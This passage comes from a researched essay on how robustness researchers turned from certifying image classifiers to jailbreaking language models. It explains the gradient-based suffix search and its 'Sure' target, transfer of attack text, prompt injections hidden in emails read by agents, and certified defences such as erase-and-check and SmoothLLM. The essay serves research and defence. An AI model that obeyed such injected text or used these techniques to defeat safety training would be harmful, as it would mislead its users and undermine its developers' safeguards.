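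*Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) offered some early evidence that nonsense triggers have meaning to the model. In GPT-2's internal representation, they lay close to the harmful text they were built to produce. The study covered only GPT-2, an old model, and left transfer as an open problem.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports tests on more than 40 models that accept pictures, in which altered pictures that jailbroke one model rarely worked on others. This was surprising because altered pictures transfer easily between image classifiers, and attack text can transfer between language models.

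Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues explained the difference with a simple model in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025). Suppose a network turns an input x into a list of internal numbers φ(x) and computes its output as a weighted sum, w · φ(x). A second network can compute exactly the same outputs with its internal numbers rotated by a matrix Q and its weights adjusted to match. Any change to x affects both networks' outputs equally, so an attack on the input transfers perfectly. But if an attacker adds the same change δ to each network's internal numbers, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), which are usually different.

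For a random rotation of H internal numbers, the strongest internal attack on the first network has, on average, about √(2/(πH)) times as large an effect on the second. With H = 4,096, that is roughly 1.2%, and the attack is as likely to push the second network's output the wrong way as the right way.

On this account, text is a shared input for language models, as pictures are for classifiers. In many models that accept both, a separate component converts the picture into embeddings, so altering the picture is more like changing one model's internal numbers. This fits the experiments, in which attacks on embeddings almost never transferred from one language model to another, while text attacks on models that accept pictures sometimes transferred with 100% success. The theory doesn't explain why a single text could work every time on one model and never on another.

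Kolter's own group studied what the attack text does inside a model. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) built 10,000 attack texts for each of four open-weight models. They used the refusal direction, the model's average internal activity on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. Other researchers had shown that adding this direction makes a model refuse harmless requests and that subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often.

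Attack text that pushed a model's activity strongly away from the refusal direction was more likely to work on new requests. Requests that barely activated the refusal direction on their own were easier to jailbreak. Whether two requests had similar meanings mattered much less. Attack text built on Llama 3.2, the harder of the two models to attack, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than text built on Qwen 2.5 did on Llama 3.2.

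This is the most detailed account of the mechanism so far, but the largest of the four models had 13 billion parameters. The study also doesn't explain why models from different companies respond to the same text. Shared training data is still a plausible reason, but none of these experiments varied the data to test this.

### How robust are newer models?

Text built on small open-weight models seems to work poorly on newer commercial ones. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) hid such text in material that an AI agent reads during a task, such as an email, to make the agent take an unauthorised action. The text succeeded 24.1% of the time on Qwen3-4B, one of the small models they built it on, but did not transfer to GPT-5. Instructions that another language model wrote and revised after seeing GPT-5's responses still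 worked on GPT-5 about 5% of the time. Getting an agent to carry out a specific action is harder than getting a chatbot to start a forbidden answer, so the change of task may explain part of the difference from 2023. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and OpenAI has released newer models since.

Robustness varies widely among open-weight models. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that the suffix attack succeeded on 5% of requests when run directly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, against 77% on a Mistral model, and attributes the difference to Meta's safety training. Comparisons between papers need care, because published success rates for the attack on the same version of Llama 2 range from 23.7% to 88%, according to *Sockpuppetting* (2026). Some of that variation comes from randomness in the search, and some from different set-ups. For example, the original paper's 88% is for requests used in the search,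 and the rate was 56% when the researchers attacked requests one at a time.

*Sockpuppetting* also suggests that developers have probably trained newer models against this well-known attack. If so, a low score may mean only that a model has learned to resist one kind of text. By the standards of image research, copying text from another model is a weak test because the attacker knows nothing about the target. The proper test is to search on the target, which outsiders can't do when a company keeps the parameters secret. Rando and colleagues point out in *Position* that even with full access, the search can miss attacks that human experts find.

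## Did computing power and open models make the change possible?

To build the suffix attack, the researchers needed processors, money and at least one chatbot whose parameters they could inspect. Processors and such chatbots became much easier to get in February 2023, when the Center for AI Safety opened a free computing cluster and Meta released its LLaMA models. Funding changed much less. The models mattered most, and there is little sign that the cost of computing drove anyone away from certificates.

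### A free cluster

In the acknowledgements of *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the researchers thank the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, for the computing power used for "many of the experiments". Zifan Wang was working there by then.

The Center for AI Safety's cluster has 256 A100s, Nvidia graphics processors that many AI companies were using at the time, and the centre employs staff to help people run projects on it. The centre lists the suffix attack first among the work the cluster has supported. The list also includes a later paper by Zou, Wang, Kolter, Fredrikson and many others.

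The Center for AI Safety's year-in-review newsletter, *AISN #28* (2023), reports that the centre's computing cluster had supported about 200 users, 63 projects and 32 papers by November 2023. In a survey of users, 70% of the laboratories that replied said their project would have been impossible "in its current scope" without the cluster. The other 30% said it sped up their work significantly.

The provider reported these answers in a newsletter that also asks for donations and does not give the number of laboratories that replied. People who receive free computing have a reason to praise it. "In its current scope" is a fairly weak phrase, since it would cover a project that, without the cluster, would have tested two models instead of ten. The survey shows that academics were short of processors, but not that the suffix attack depended on this cluster.

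### Why the search needs a model's weights

The search begins with 20 tokens of filler after a harmful request. Its goal is to make the model start its reply with a phrase of agreement, which the researchers call the target. It measures progress with a loss:

L = −log p(target | request and added text)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the target, so a lower L is better for the attacker.

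The program represents the token at each of the 20 positions as a list with one entry for every token in the model's vocabulary, set to 1 for the current token and 0 for the others. The gradient of L with respect to each entry roughly estimates how much L would change if that entry's token were swapped in. The program shortlists the 256 most promising tokens for each position and picks 512 swaps at random from the shortlists. It then runs the model on each swap to find the true L, keeps the best one and repeats the process, by default for 500 rounds.

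To compute the gradient, the program has to work backwards from the output through every layer, using each layer's weights (parameters). People who use a commercial chatbot through a website see only its replies, so they can't do this. They usually can't compute L either, because the website doesn't show the probabilities.

Even someone who could measure L would struggle without the gradient. LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so each round has 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible swaps, and testing them all would take 1,250 times as many runs as testing 512. Attackers without the weights can use other methods, as Wong's group did in early 2023, or copy text that someone found on an open-weight model and hope it transfers.

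### When the models arrived

| Model | Weights available | Parameters | Trained to refuse harmful requests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | up to 1.5 billion | No |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | No |
| LLaMA | February 2023 | 7 to 65 billion | No |
| Vicuna | April 2023 | 7 and 13 billion | Indirectly, through ChatGPT's answers |
| Llama 2 chat models | July 2023 | 7 to 70 billion | Yes |

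Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and at first gave the weights only to researchers who applied. Within about a week, someone leaked them online. A group of academics announced Vicuna on 30 March and released weights a few days later. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July. Zou and colleagues posted the suffix attack on 27 July with results on Llama 2, so unless Meta gave them early access, they ran those experiments within nine days.

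Open weights also let researchers benefit from computing that someone else has done. By Meta's figures, training the smallest LLaMA took about 82,000 hours of A100 time. That would have occupied all 256 of the centre's processors for nearly two weeks, and the resulting model had no training in how to answer questions or refuse them. Vicuna's makers put the cost of turning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA into a chatbot at about $300, since Meta had already paid for the more expensive original training. Kolter had benefited from others' computing in the same way in his 2022 smoothing result.

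### Was attacking cheaper than certifying?

Randomized smoothing uses 100,000 noisy copies of a picture for each certificate, so Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet picture in 2019. At that rate, all 50,000 validation pictures would have taken 64 days. They therefore certified only 500, which would take about 15 hours.

The large number of copies comes from the statistics. Suppose that all n noisy copies get the same label. The method still can't conclude that every possible copy would, so the largest radius it can certify is

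R = σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

where α is the accepted chance of a wrong certificate. With α = 0.001, a thousand copies allow a radius of at most 2.46σ and a hundred thousand allow 3.81σ. A hundredfold increase in computation raises the limit by only about half.

Classifying a picture with a smoothed classifier takes much less computation than certifying the result. Using 100 copies of each picture, Cohen and colleagues could run the classifier in 0.15 seconds, although it gave no answer for 12% of pictures.

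Using the suffix attack on one request takes roughly as much arithmetic as certifying 300 pictures. Zou and colleagues did not publish how many processor hours they used, so this estimate relies on the attack's standard settings. The search for a suffix that works on one request tests 512 candidates in each of 500 steps, which takes 256,000 runs of a language model. Each run of a 7-billion-parameter model on 70 tokens takes about 10¹² arithmetic operations, so the whole search takes roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁷. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet network needs about 8 × 10⁹ operations per run, and certifying one picture takes 100,000 runs, or about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations.

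Searching for one piece of text that works on 25 requests can take up to 25 times as much computation on each model as searching for one that works on a single request. It also needs a lot of memory. The researchers built one of their attack texts using four models at once, two with 7 billion parameters and two with 13 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone fill about 80 gigabytes, while the gaming card that Cohen and colleagues used for their timings had 11 gigabytes of memory.

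Lipschitz-bound networks, by contrast, use most of their computation in training. Hu and colleagues trained each ImageNet network on a machine with eight A100s, going through the training pictures 400 times. Certifying pictures afterwards took very little computation. The researchers could not train several rival kinds of certified network to completion on ImageNet, partly because those methods did not easily fit in memory.

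Computing power limited certification research, but less over time. In 2017, training a small classifier of handwritten digits with convex relaxation took about five hours, between a hundred and a thousand times as much computation as ordinary training. If the amount of computation were going to make these researchers leave the field, they would probably have left then, but they stayed and found faster methods. The centre's cluster could also have helped with certification. Even if its processors were no faster than the card Cohen and colleagues used, 256 of them could have certified the full ImageNet validation set by smoothing in about six hours.

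The attack paper's criticism that vision defences are inefficient mainly concerns the computation their users must run. A company that wanted smoothing certificates would have to compute a new one for every picture, while an attacker can run one search and paste the result into hundreds of requests. This may have made certificates look like a poor use of effort to researchers who wanted people to adopt their work, but more processors in a university laboratory would not have removed that obstacle to adoption.

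The attack also did not succeed simply by using more computing than earlier ones. Zou and colleagues gave the earlier AutoPrompt method the same number of model runs per round. AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests swaps only there, while the new search tests swaps at every position. That small change produced most of the difference in results on Llama 2.

### Who paid

The attack paper acknowledges three sources of government funding: an agreement with DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the Air Force Research Laboratory; a multi-university grant from the Army Research Office; and a grant from the National Science Foundation. The fiscal years in the award numbers are 2015, 2021 and 2019, respectively. All three awards predate ChatGPT, so the agencies can't have made them to fund attacks on it.

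The DARPA agreement also paid for research on certificates. Hu and colleagues' 2023 ImageNet paper and the 2021 paper that introduced Lipschitz-bound networks both cite the same agreement number. Both also acknowledge the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon that the US Department of Defense funds. In Kolter's group, a DARPA award for young faculty supported the first convex relaxation paper, and Bosch supported Cohen's work on smoothing. The attack paper's acknowledgements don't mention Bosch.

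Acknowledgements list funders but not amounts, and researchers often include every grant that covered part of someone's salary. Still, Fredrikson's group evidently did not need a new sponsor to move from certified robustness to attacking language models.

Donors concerned about AI safety were also paying for robustness research at the university. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a large share of AI safety work, recommended $330,000 over three years for Kolter's research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". The announcement is undated, so it is unclear whether the money came before he turned to chatbots. But safety donors were willing to fund work on adversarial examples before there was a popular chatbot to attack. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Mellon University — Research on Adversarial Examples* (2022) records a three-year grant of $343,235 to his colleague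 Aditi Raghunathan, awarded in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT, and mentions earlier support from August 2021. Neither grant description specifies language models.

Funding aimed more directly at language models came later. In February 2025 Kolter joined a $10 million programme set up by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, to study why attacks transfer between models. The programme supports 27 projects and offers them computing power from the Center for AI Safety, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*. It came two years too late to explain the change, but it may help explain why the work continued.

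### Could they have built it in 2021?

Most of the technical parts existed by 2021, including AutoPrompt and universal triggers. Researchers had used gradients to choose word swaps since 2017, and Nvidia had been selling the A100 processor since 2020. Anyone could download GPT-J starting in June 2021. It was nearly as large as the smaller Vicuna model, so a lab with a few good processors could have run the same search on it.

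But GPT-J had not been trained to refuse anything, so making it write something vile would have surprised few people. BlenderBot 2, a chatbot that Meta released in July 2021 with some training to avoid offensive replies, was probably the closest to a suitable target. But it was built for short, friendly conversation and could not have given useful instructions for a crime.

Before ChatGPT, there was also no famous product to transfer the attack to, and hardly anyone was jailbreaking chatbots by hand. Zou and colleagues took the goal of their search, making the model begin its reply with "Sure", from people who were doing this.

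The reverse case is having the models of 2023 without the cluster. At 40% of its top speed, an A100 would need about half an hour for one search of 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, and probably longer in practice. The researchers attacked about 200 targets one at a time on each of two models, which would take about 200 processor-hours, or roughly a day on a machine like the one Hu and colleagues used. Comparisons with other methods and searches over many requests would have added a good deal to this. Without the cluster, the paper would probably have appeared later, with fewer experiments, and it might not have covered Llama 2. But a well-equipped university group could probably still have obtained the main result.

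Open weights were closer to a requirement, at least for people outside the big companies. Researchers inside them had fewer obstacles. Google had plenty of processors, its own safety-trained chatbots and Nicholas Carlini, one of the best-known attackers of image classifiers. Yet Carlini and his colleagues published their first attempt to break aligned chatbots only a month before the suffix attack, and they used public models. Company secrecy may account for some of that delay, but the timing also suggests that even researchers with the means took up the problem only once millions of people were using chatbots.

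## Did moves of students and staff cause the change, or spread it?

Kolter and Fredrikson stayed at Carnegie Mellon throughout, so neither turned to attacking chatbots because of a new employer. But machine learning professors do much of their research through students and postdocs, and by 2024 most of those who had developed robustness certificates with them had left or changed subject.

If those departures ended the work on certificates, the number of new certificate papers should have dropped soon afterward. If newcomers brought the work on attacks, they should have worked on something similar before they came. If chatbots drew researchers to attacks wherever they worked, those who never moved should have changed subject at about the same time.

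| Person | At Carnegie Mellon | Main subjects in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Wong | Doctoral student, 2015 to 2020 | Attacks on language models, explanations of model decisions |
| Jeremy Cohen | Doctoral student by 2019, gone by August 2024 | How training algorithms behave |
| Huan Zhang | Postdoc, January 2021 to July 2023 | Verification |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Assistant professor from autumn 2022 | Language models, accuracy on unfamiliar data |
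| Andy Zou | Doctoral student by January 2023 | Language models |
| Zifan Wang | Doctoral student until 2023 | Certificates, attacks on language models |
| Alexander Robey | Postdoc from September 2024 | Robust classifiers, jailbreaks (at Pennsylvania) |

### The students who built the certificates

Wong left Kolter's group in 2020. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists two years as a postdoc at MIT under Aleksander Mądry, then an assistant professorship at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) from 2022. Most of his papers with Mądry were about finding faults in trained networks. Kolter's group kept posting certification preprints at the same rate until late 2022.

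Cohen, the first author of the smoothing paper, stopped working on certificates without changing institutions. While still a doctoral student under Kolter and a second adviser, Cohen published a 2021 conference paper on what happens inside gradient descent, the standard procedure for training networks, and then kept to that subject. This change came well before both ChatGPT and Cohen's move to the Flatiron Institute, a research centre in New York, which took place in August 2024 according to the Simons Foundation's *Jeremy Cohen, Ph.D*. Cohen may have changed subject because the 2019 paper had left so little to prove about smoothing.

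Rosenfeld, the paper's other student author, also went in a different direction. His ML Anthology page, *Rosenfeld, Elan*, includes work from 2023 and 2024 on learning causes from data, estimating how badly a model will do when its data change, and optimisation. Neither of Kolter's student co-authors on smoothing seems to have moved from certificates to jailbreaks.

It is hard to argue that departures ended the certification work on Fredrikson's side, because that work continued. Klas Leino, first author of the 2021 Lipschitz paper, kept working on certification. The bibliography page *Klas Leino* lists at least four separate works on the subject in 2023 and one at a 2024 conference, after the suffix attack had appeared. Fredrikson was still publishing Lipschitz certificates with Kai Hu in 2026.

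### A verification specialist comes and goes

Zhang's career is the best evidence that departures mattered. He earned his doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020, was a postdoc at Carnegie Mellon from January 2021 to July 2023, and became an assistant professor in Illinois in August 2023, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Huan Zhang*. Kolter's group shifted its emphasis to verification in 2021, the year Zhang arrived.

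Much of that work came from a team based mostly outside Carnegie Mellon. In 2021 the team's program won a yearly contest for software that tries to prove stated properties of neural networks. The award certificate from the organiser, VNN-COMP (2021), lists nine people at four universities, and only Zhang and Kolter were at Carnegie Mellon. So Kolter's steady output of robustness certificates after Wong left depended a good deal on one postdoc, Zhang, and his outside collaborators.

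Zhang's departure is a better explanation for why Kolter's run of certification preprints never resumed than for why it stopped. The run ended in October 2022, when Zhang still had nine months left at the university. He may have been busy looking for a professorship by then, but ChatGPT also came out in those months, and the publication record isn't enough to separate the two effects.

Research on verification continued. Zhang's team won the contest every year from 2021 to 2025, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* describes further work there with the same software. A count of Kolter's papers shows a decline in verification work, but part of that work had moved from Carnegie Mellon to Illinois.

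### What the newcomers brought

Zou, the first author of the suffix attack, earned his first two degrees at the University of California, Berkeley, under Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt. His homepage lists seven papers published before the attack, none of them mainly about attacks. One introduced a test of language models' knowledge in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Others used text-based games to check whether AI agents behave morally, or tested language models' ability to forecast world events. A 2022 paper on training image classifiers included resistance to attackers among several safety goals.

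A statement Zou wrote after joining Carnegie Mellon, on the Future of Life Institute's page *Andy Zou*, suggests the same. In it, he said he was building tests for deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in AI agents, and mentioned robustness as a separate interest.

Zou therefore brought experience with language models and a concern about advanced AI, while his new advisers, Kolter and Fredrikson, already knew how to attack neural networks. That combination may well have helped bring about the change. But his first known paper with Fredrikson, in January 2023, was about certifying ImageNet classifiers, which does not fit well with the idea that he steered the group away from certificates. Kolter's group was also taking up language models without Zou, who did not co-write its March 2023 defence for text classifiers or its two papers on large language models that June.

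Zou is the first author of the suffix attack paper, which in this field usually means that he did the largest share of the work. Nobody can say whether the others would have written it that summer without him. He may also have brought useful contacts. Dan Hendrycks co-authored all seven of the earlier papers and directs the Center for AI Safety, which supplied computing power for the attack and had hired Wang. None of the researchers has said how those arrangements came about.

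At first sight, Wang's affiliations suggest that moves influenced the change. The ImageNet certification paper by Hu and colleagues lists him at the Center for AI Safety and his four co-authors at Carnegie Mellon. In July 2023, when the attack came out, Carnegie Mellon called him an alumnus. So he had left the university for an AI safety organisation by the time he was attacking chatbots.

However, Wang did not drop certificates when he changed employer. In October 2023 he and Fredrikson, who had not moved, were authors of both the paper defending certification and the paper with the next improvement to Lipschitz networks. Wang later joined Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers, where his papers included several on red-teaming. In 2026, according to Wang's *Research Publications*, he led the adversarial robustness work for the safety report on an AI model called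 Muse Spark. Such employers gave him reasons to keep working on language models, but they don't explain how he started.

Raghunathan came in autumn 2022, which would fit the idea that a newcomer changed the group's direction. She had worked on certified defences during her doctorate at Stanford, which she finished under Percy Liang in 2021, according to ICLR's *Aditi Raghunathan*. But she had partly turned to language models before she arrived. ML Anthology's *Raghunathan, Aditi* lists a paper from early 2022, with Liang and others, on how these models learn from examples in a prompt. A paper she wrote with Kolter that year was on a different subject, predicting how accurate a network will be on unfamiliar data.

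Raghunathan's closest link to the suffix attack is the automated search for harmful prompts that she posted in March 2023 with three others, including Steinhardt, Zou's former adviser. This shows that people around the Carnegie Mellon group were thinking about similar problems, but Raghunathan was not an author of the attack, and her interest in language models began at Stanford or Berkeley.

### A second centre in Pennsylvania

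Penn had a robustness group before Wong got there. In 2019, Hamed Hassani and George Pappas, both professors of electrical engineering, published a method for estimating how much a network can amplify a change in its input. Their co-authors included Robey, then a doctoral student, and Mahyar Fazlyab, who later wrote a verification paper with Wong and Kolter. So the two universities were connected before any of the moves between them.

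Wong began working on language models without Hassani or Pappas. He wrote the February 2023 paper with Maus and two other colleagues at Penn. That year he also gave a keynote, "Adversarial Prompting: Return of the Adversarial Example", at a security workshop. The title suggests that he too saw the subject as an old one coming back.

The two groups came together in the autumn. In October 2023, Patrick Chao, one of Wong's co-authors in February, joined Robey, Wong, Hassani, Pappas and Edgar Dobriban on an attack, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. *SMOOTHLLM*, by Robey, Wong and colleagues, presented a defence the same month. A second defence, *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, and a shared test, *JailbreakBench*, followed in 2024. Both included researchers from outside Penn.

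Robey's doctorate, from August 2018 to August 2024, covers the whole change, and he stayed at the same university with the same advisers, Hassani and Pappas, throughout. His dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), starts with adversarial examples for image classifiers, moves on to models whose data change after training, and ends with jailbreaks. A chapter in the middle part covers certifying networks against realistic changes to their inputs. He published that work at a conference in 2023 and was writing about jailbreaks the same year.

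Wong's arrival in 2022 complicates this. He published on hostile prompts eight months before Robey, Hassani and Pappas did, and then worked with them, so they probably took up the subject sooner than they would have without him. But he can't have brought it from Carnegie Mellon, because he left more than two years before ChatGPT existed, and his first paper on hostile prompts came five months before the suffix attack. He did bring long experience of attacking and defending image classifiers.

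Other organizations used the Penn group's methods without hiring anyone from it. According to Wong's CV, Meta used the twenty-queries attack while developing its Llama 3 models, and Google used *JailbreakBench* to test Gemini 1.5.

In September 2024, fourteen months after the suffix attack, Robey moved to Carnegie Mellon as a postdoc with Kolter. His CV also lists consulting for Gray Swan from that month, with Fredrikson as his contact. Kolter and Wong had served on Robey's dissertation committee, and Kolter and Robey had posted a joint paper that March on writing prompts for image generators. By the time Kolter recruited him, Robey had already made the same change elsewhere.

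### The same change at Maryland

The University of Maryland had its own certified-robustness researchers. Aounon Kumar and others there proved some of the limits of randomized smoothing in 2020, and Kumar wrote a dissertation on certified robustness. Kumar's homepage now features work on language models, including *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* and *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*.

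Five Maryland researchers wrote the March 2023 paper on detecting AI-generated text, including Soheil Feizi, a professor who had also co-written the 2020 paper on smoothing. They showed how people could rewrite AI-generated text to evade detectors, which is an attack in the old sense, though not a jailbreak. Maryland isn't a perfect comparison as a group without moves, because Kumar later went to Harvard. But he left after the detection paper appeared, and Feizi changed subject without moving.

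Also in March 2023, Kolter's group posted its first defence for text classifiers, and Raghunathan and her co-authors posted their search for harmful prompts. Wong's paper had come out in February, and Carlini and colleagues, several at Google, followed in June. Moves between universities can't explain why so many robustness researchers turned to language within about five months. ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022 fits the timing far better. Moves had more influence on who worked together, and Zhang's move probably helped keep Kolter from going back to verification.

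Not everyone turned to chatbots. Leino and Zhang stayed with certificates and Cohen stayed with the theory of training, so researchers' own interests clearly had some influence. Kumar and Feizi did take up jailbreaks in September 2023, with colleagues at Harvard, but they tried to certify a defence against them.

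## Why did attacks come before guarantees, and have guarantees returned?

None of the three kinds of proof that Kolter and Fredrikson had helped invent worked on a chatbot. Attacks had come first for images too, and Wong and Kolter's first certificate came four years after the discovery of adversarial examples. For chatbots, other researchers proposed guarantees within three months of the suffix attack, but these are much weaker than the ones for images.

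### What a certificate needs

To certify a model, researchers need a limited set of inputs and a property that a computer can check, and they have neither for chatbots. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* points out that chatbots also generate text partly at random, so researchers have to compare distributions of possible replies instead of single answers.

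Limiting the attacker can still leave too many possible inputs to test one by one. If an attacker may only add 20 tokens to the end of a request, as in the suffix attack, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000²⁰ suffixes, or about 10⁹⁰. A norm ball also holds too many pictures to test individually, but the Carnegie Mellon methods depend on those pictures being close together, whereas two suffixes may have nothing in common.

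Swapping one token for another changes a language model's input so much that a Lipschitz bound becomes too loose to rule anything out. Convex relaxation overestimates the range of possible outputs, and with changes this large in a network with billions of parameters, the overestimate would probably be too great for the result to be useful.

Randomized smoothing looked more promising because it doesn't examine the network's internals. But it adds noise to pixels, and *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes that such noise is not well defined for text, which consists of separate words. To adapt smoothing, researchers had to alter prompts in other ways, such as deleting words or replacing letters at random.

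The suffix search aimed only to make the model begin with a phrase of agreement, such as "Sure". If the model did so but didn't give the requested instructions, the researchers lost only one attempt. A proof that the model can never begin with "Sure" would be nearly useless, because the model might still give the instructions after a different opening.

### Deleting the attacker's text

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, September 2023) introduced a way to certify against suffixes without considering them one by one. Its program, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter, a second model that labels a text as harmful or safe. The program runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a chosen limit d. If the filter labels any of these texts harmful, the program rejects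 the prompt.

The guarantee is that, for a harmful request P and any suffix S of at most d tokens,

if the filter flags P, then erase-and-check flags P + S

The guarantee holds because the program at some point deletes exactly as many tokens as S contains, which leaves P, and the filter flags P. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker adds six tokens of gibberish to a request for bomb-making instructions. With d = 10, the program checks 11 texts, and the one with six tokens deleted is the original request. This works whatever gibberish the attacker chooses, so the guarantee also covers suffixes that nobody has found yet.

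The certified accuracy on harmful requests is therefore at least the filter's accuracy on the same requests without an attack. This accuracy was 92% on 520 requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 requests with DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the job. All the requests came from AdvBench, the list compiled for the suffix attack. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Kumar and colleagues used the list's other 400 requests to train and validate DistilBERT, and the list is repetitive. Robey and colleagues counted 24 entries that ask for nearly the same instructions for making a bomb.

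Still, much of the protection comes from the deletions. When Kumar and colleagues ran a version of the suffix attack on the small filter alone, 20 added tokens were enough to make it label every harmful prompt safe.

They also compared their method with a majority vote like the one in randomized smoothing. A majority vote requires about half of the shortened prompts to look harmful, so the certificate can never cover a suffix longer than d/2 tokens. Erase-and-check can reject a prompt when just one shortened version looks harmful, because its certificate covers only harmful prompts. Harmless prompts don't need one, since hardly anyone would attack a harmless request to have it refused.

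The amount of computation depends on where the attacker can add text. The table assumes a prompt of n = 36 tokens, made up of a 16-token request (about the average length in AdvBench) and 20 tokens from the attacker. The program has to allow for up to d = 20 added tokens.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Growth in the number of checks | Checks for this prompt |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 21 |
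| In one block anywhere | n × d | 531 |
| Scattered anywhere | nᵈ | about 55 billion |

For k separate blocks, the number of shortened prompts to check grows as (nd)ᵏ. On one A100 processor with the small filter, allowing for a single block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt, while allowing for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds. Kumar and colleagues also offer faster versions that check only some of the shortened prompts. One caught over 90% of attacked prompts with 30% of the checks, but these versions come with no guarantee.

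More checks also mean more false alarms. For example, deleting the last word of "How do I blow up a school photo?" makes a harmless question look dangerous. Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by training the small filter on shortened versions of harmless prompts. With Llama 2 as the filter, the program passed 97% of harmless prompts when it deleted up to 20 tokens from the end, but its accuracy fell faster when it deleted blocks from the middle.

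The main limit of the guarantee is that the original request has to appear in the prompt word for word. The proof does not cover an attacker who rewords the request or spreads it over several messages, or any request that the filter would have missed anyway.

### Voting over altered prompts

SmoothLLM, which Robey, Wong, Hassani and Pappas posted in October 2023, stays closer to randomized smoothing. It makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a percentage q of the characters in each, and collects the model's reply to every copy. A second program classifies each reply as a jailbreak or not. SmoothLLM then takes a majority vote and returns one of the replies in the majority.

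Robey and colleagues designed it this way because suffixes from the July attack turned out to be fragile. Changing a tenth of a suffix's characters could cut its success rate to below 1%. They turned this observation into an assumption, that a suffix is "k-unstable". Such a suffix stops working when k or more of its characters change and otherwise keeps working. If a is the chance that the changes to one copy defeat the attack, the chance that the whole defence succeeds is

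Σ C(N, t) aᵗ (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

The paper's average prompt for Llama 2 has 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. With N = 10 and q = 5%, the program picks 8 characters in each of ten copies and replaces each with a random one from a set of 100. If k = 2, changing at least two suffix characters breaks the attack, and the chance of this in each copy is a = 98.6%. The defence fails only if the attack still works in six or more of the ten copies, and the chance of that is less than one in 500 million.

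If the suffix is sturdier, with k = 5, a drops to 49.9% and the defence succeeds only 62% of the time. Raising q to 10%, or 16 characters, raises a to 99.1% and makes success almost certain again, but it also garbles ordinary prompts twice as much.

The weak point of SmoothLLM's guarantee is its assumption that an attack fails once at least k characters of its suffix are changed. Randomized smoothing needs many thousands of copies of a picture, but its guarantee covers every change inside the ball. SmoothLLM can use as few as ten copies because it relies on this assumption. Nobody can check the assumption for an unseen suffix, and an attacker who knows about the defence has good reason to look for a suffix that still works after more changes.

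*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that the assumption rarely holds. As more characters change, attack success rates fall exponentially instead of dropping to zero at a fixed number. The paper proposes a weaker assumption, that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k or more characters have changed. In the example with k = 2, setting ε to 0.2 lowers a from 98.6% to about 79%, but the ten-copy vote still succeeds at least 99.2% of the time. The vote can therefore tolerate considerable error in the assumption, but researchers still have to estimate k and ε from known attacks.

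In tests, SmoothLLM was very effective against the attack it was built to stop. Suffixes succeeded 98% of the time on undefended Vicuna and about half the time on undefended Llama 2, and SmoothLLM cut both rates to below 1% when it used more than six copies and scattered changes. It was less effective against the twenty-queries attack from Wong's group, which writes readable prompts that the suffix theorem doesn't cover. SmoothLLM cut that attack's success rate from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4.

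Robey and colleagues also proved that the suffix search cannot attack SmoothLLM directly, because the defence has no usable gradient. This is only slightly reassuring, because Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke a series of image defences with the same property in 2018. The SmoothLLM team also built and attacked a substitute that has gradients. The resulting suffixes were no stronger than ordinary ones, but this is only one team's attempt to break its own defence.

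The garbling affects honest users too. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, Llama 2 scored 76.7% undefended. With 20 copies and q = 5%, it scored 70.3% when the program changed a run of neighbouring characters and 64.3% when it changed scattered ones, as in the worked example. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), which Wong and Robey co-wrote, replaces the random characters with rewordings that keep the meaning. It reports a better balance between safety and usefulness than rival defences on three models, but its listed contributions are experimental and include no proof.

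### Circuit breakers and safety pretraining

In June 2024 Kolter, Fredrikson and eight others published a different kind of defence, called circuit breakers, in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024). It comes with no proof. The method retrains a model using two collections of text. Training pushes the model's internal activity on harmful replies away from the original model's until the two are at right angles, while keeping its activity on ordinary conversations close to the original. If an attacker gets the retrained model to start a harmful reply, it should then drift into a refusal or nonsense.

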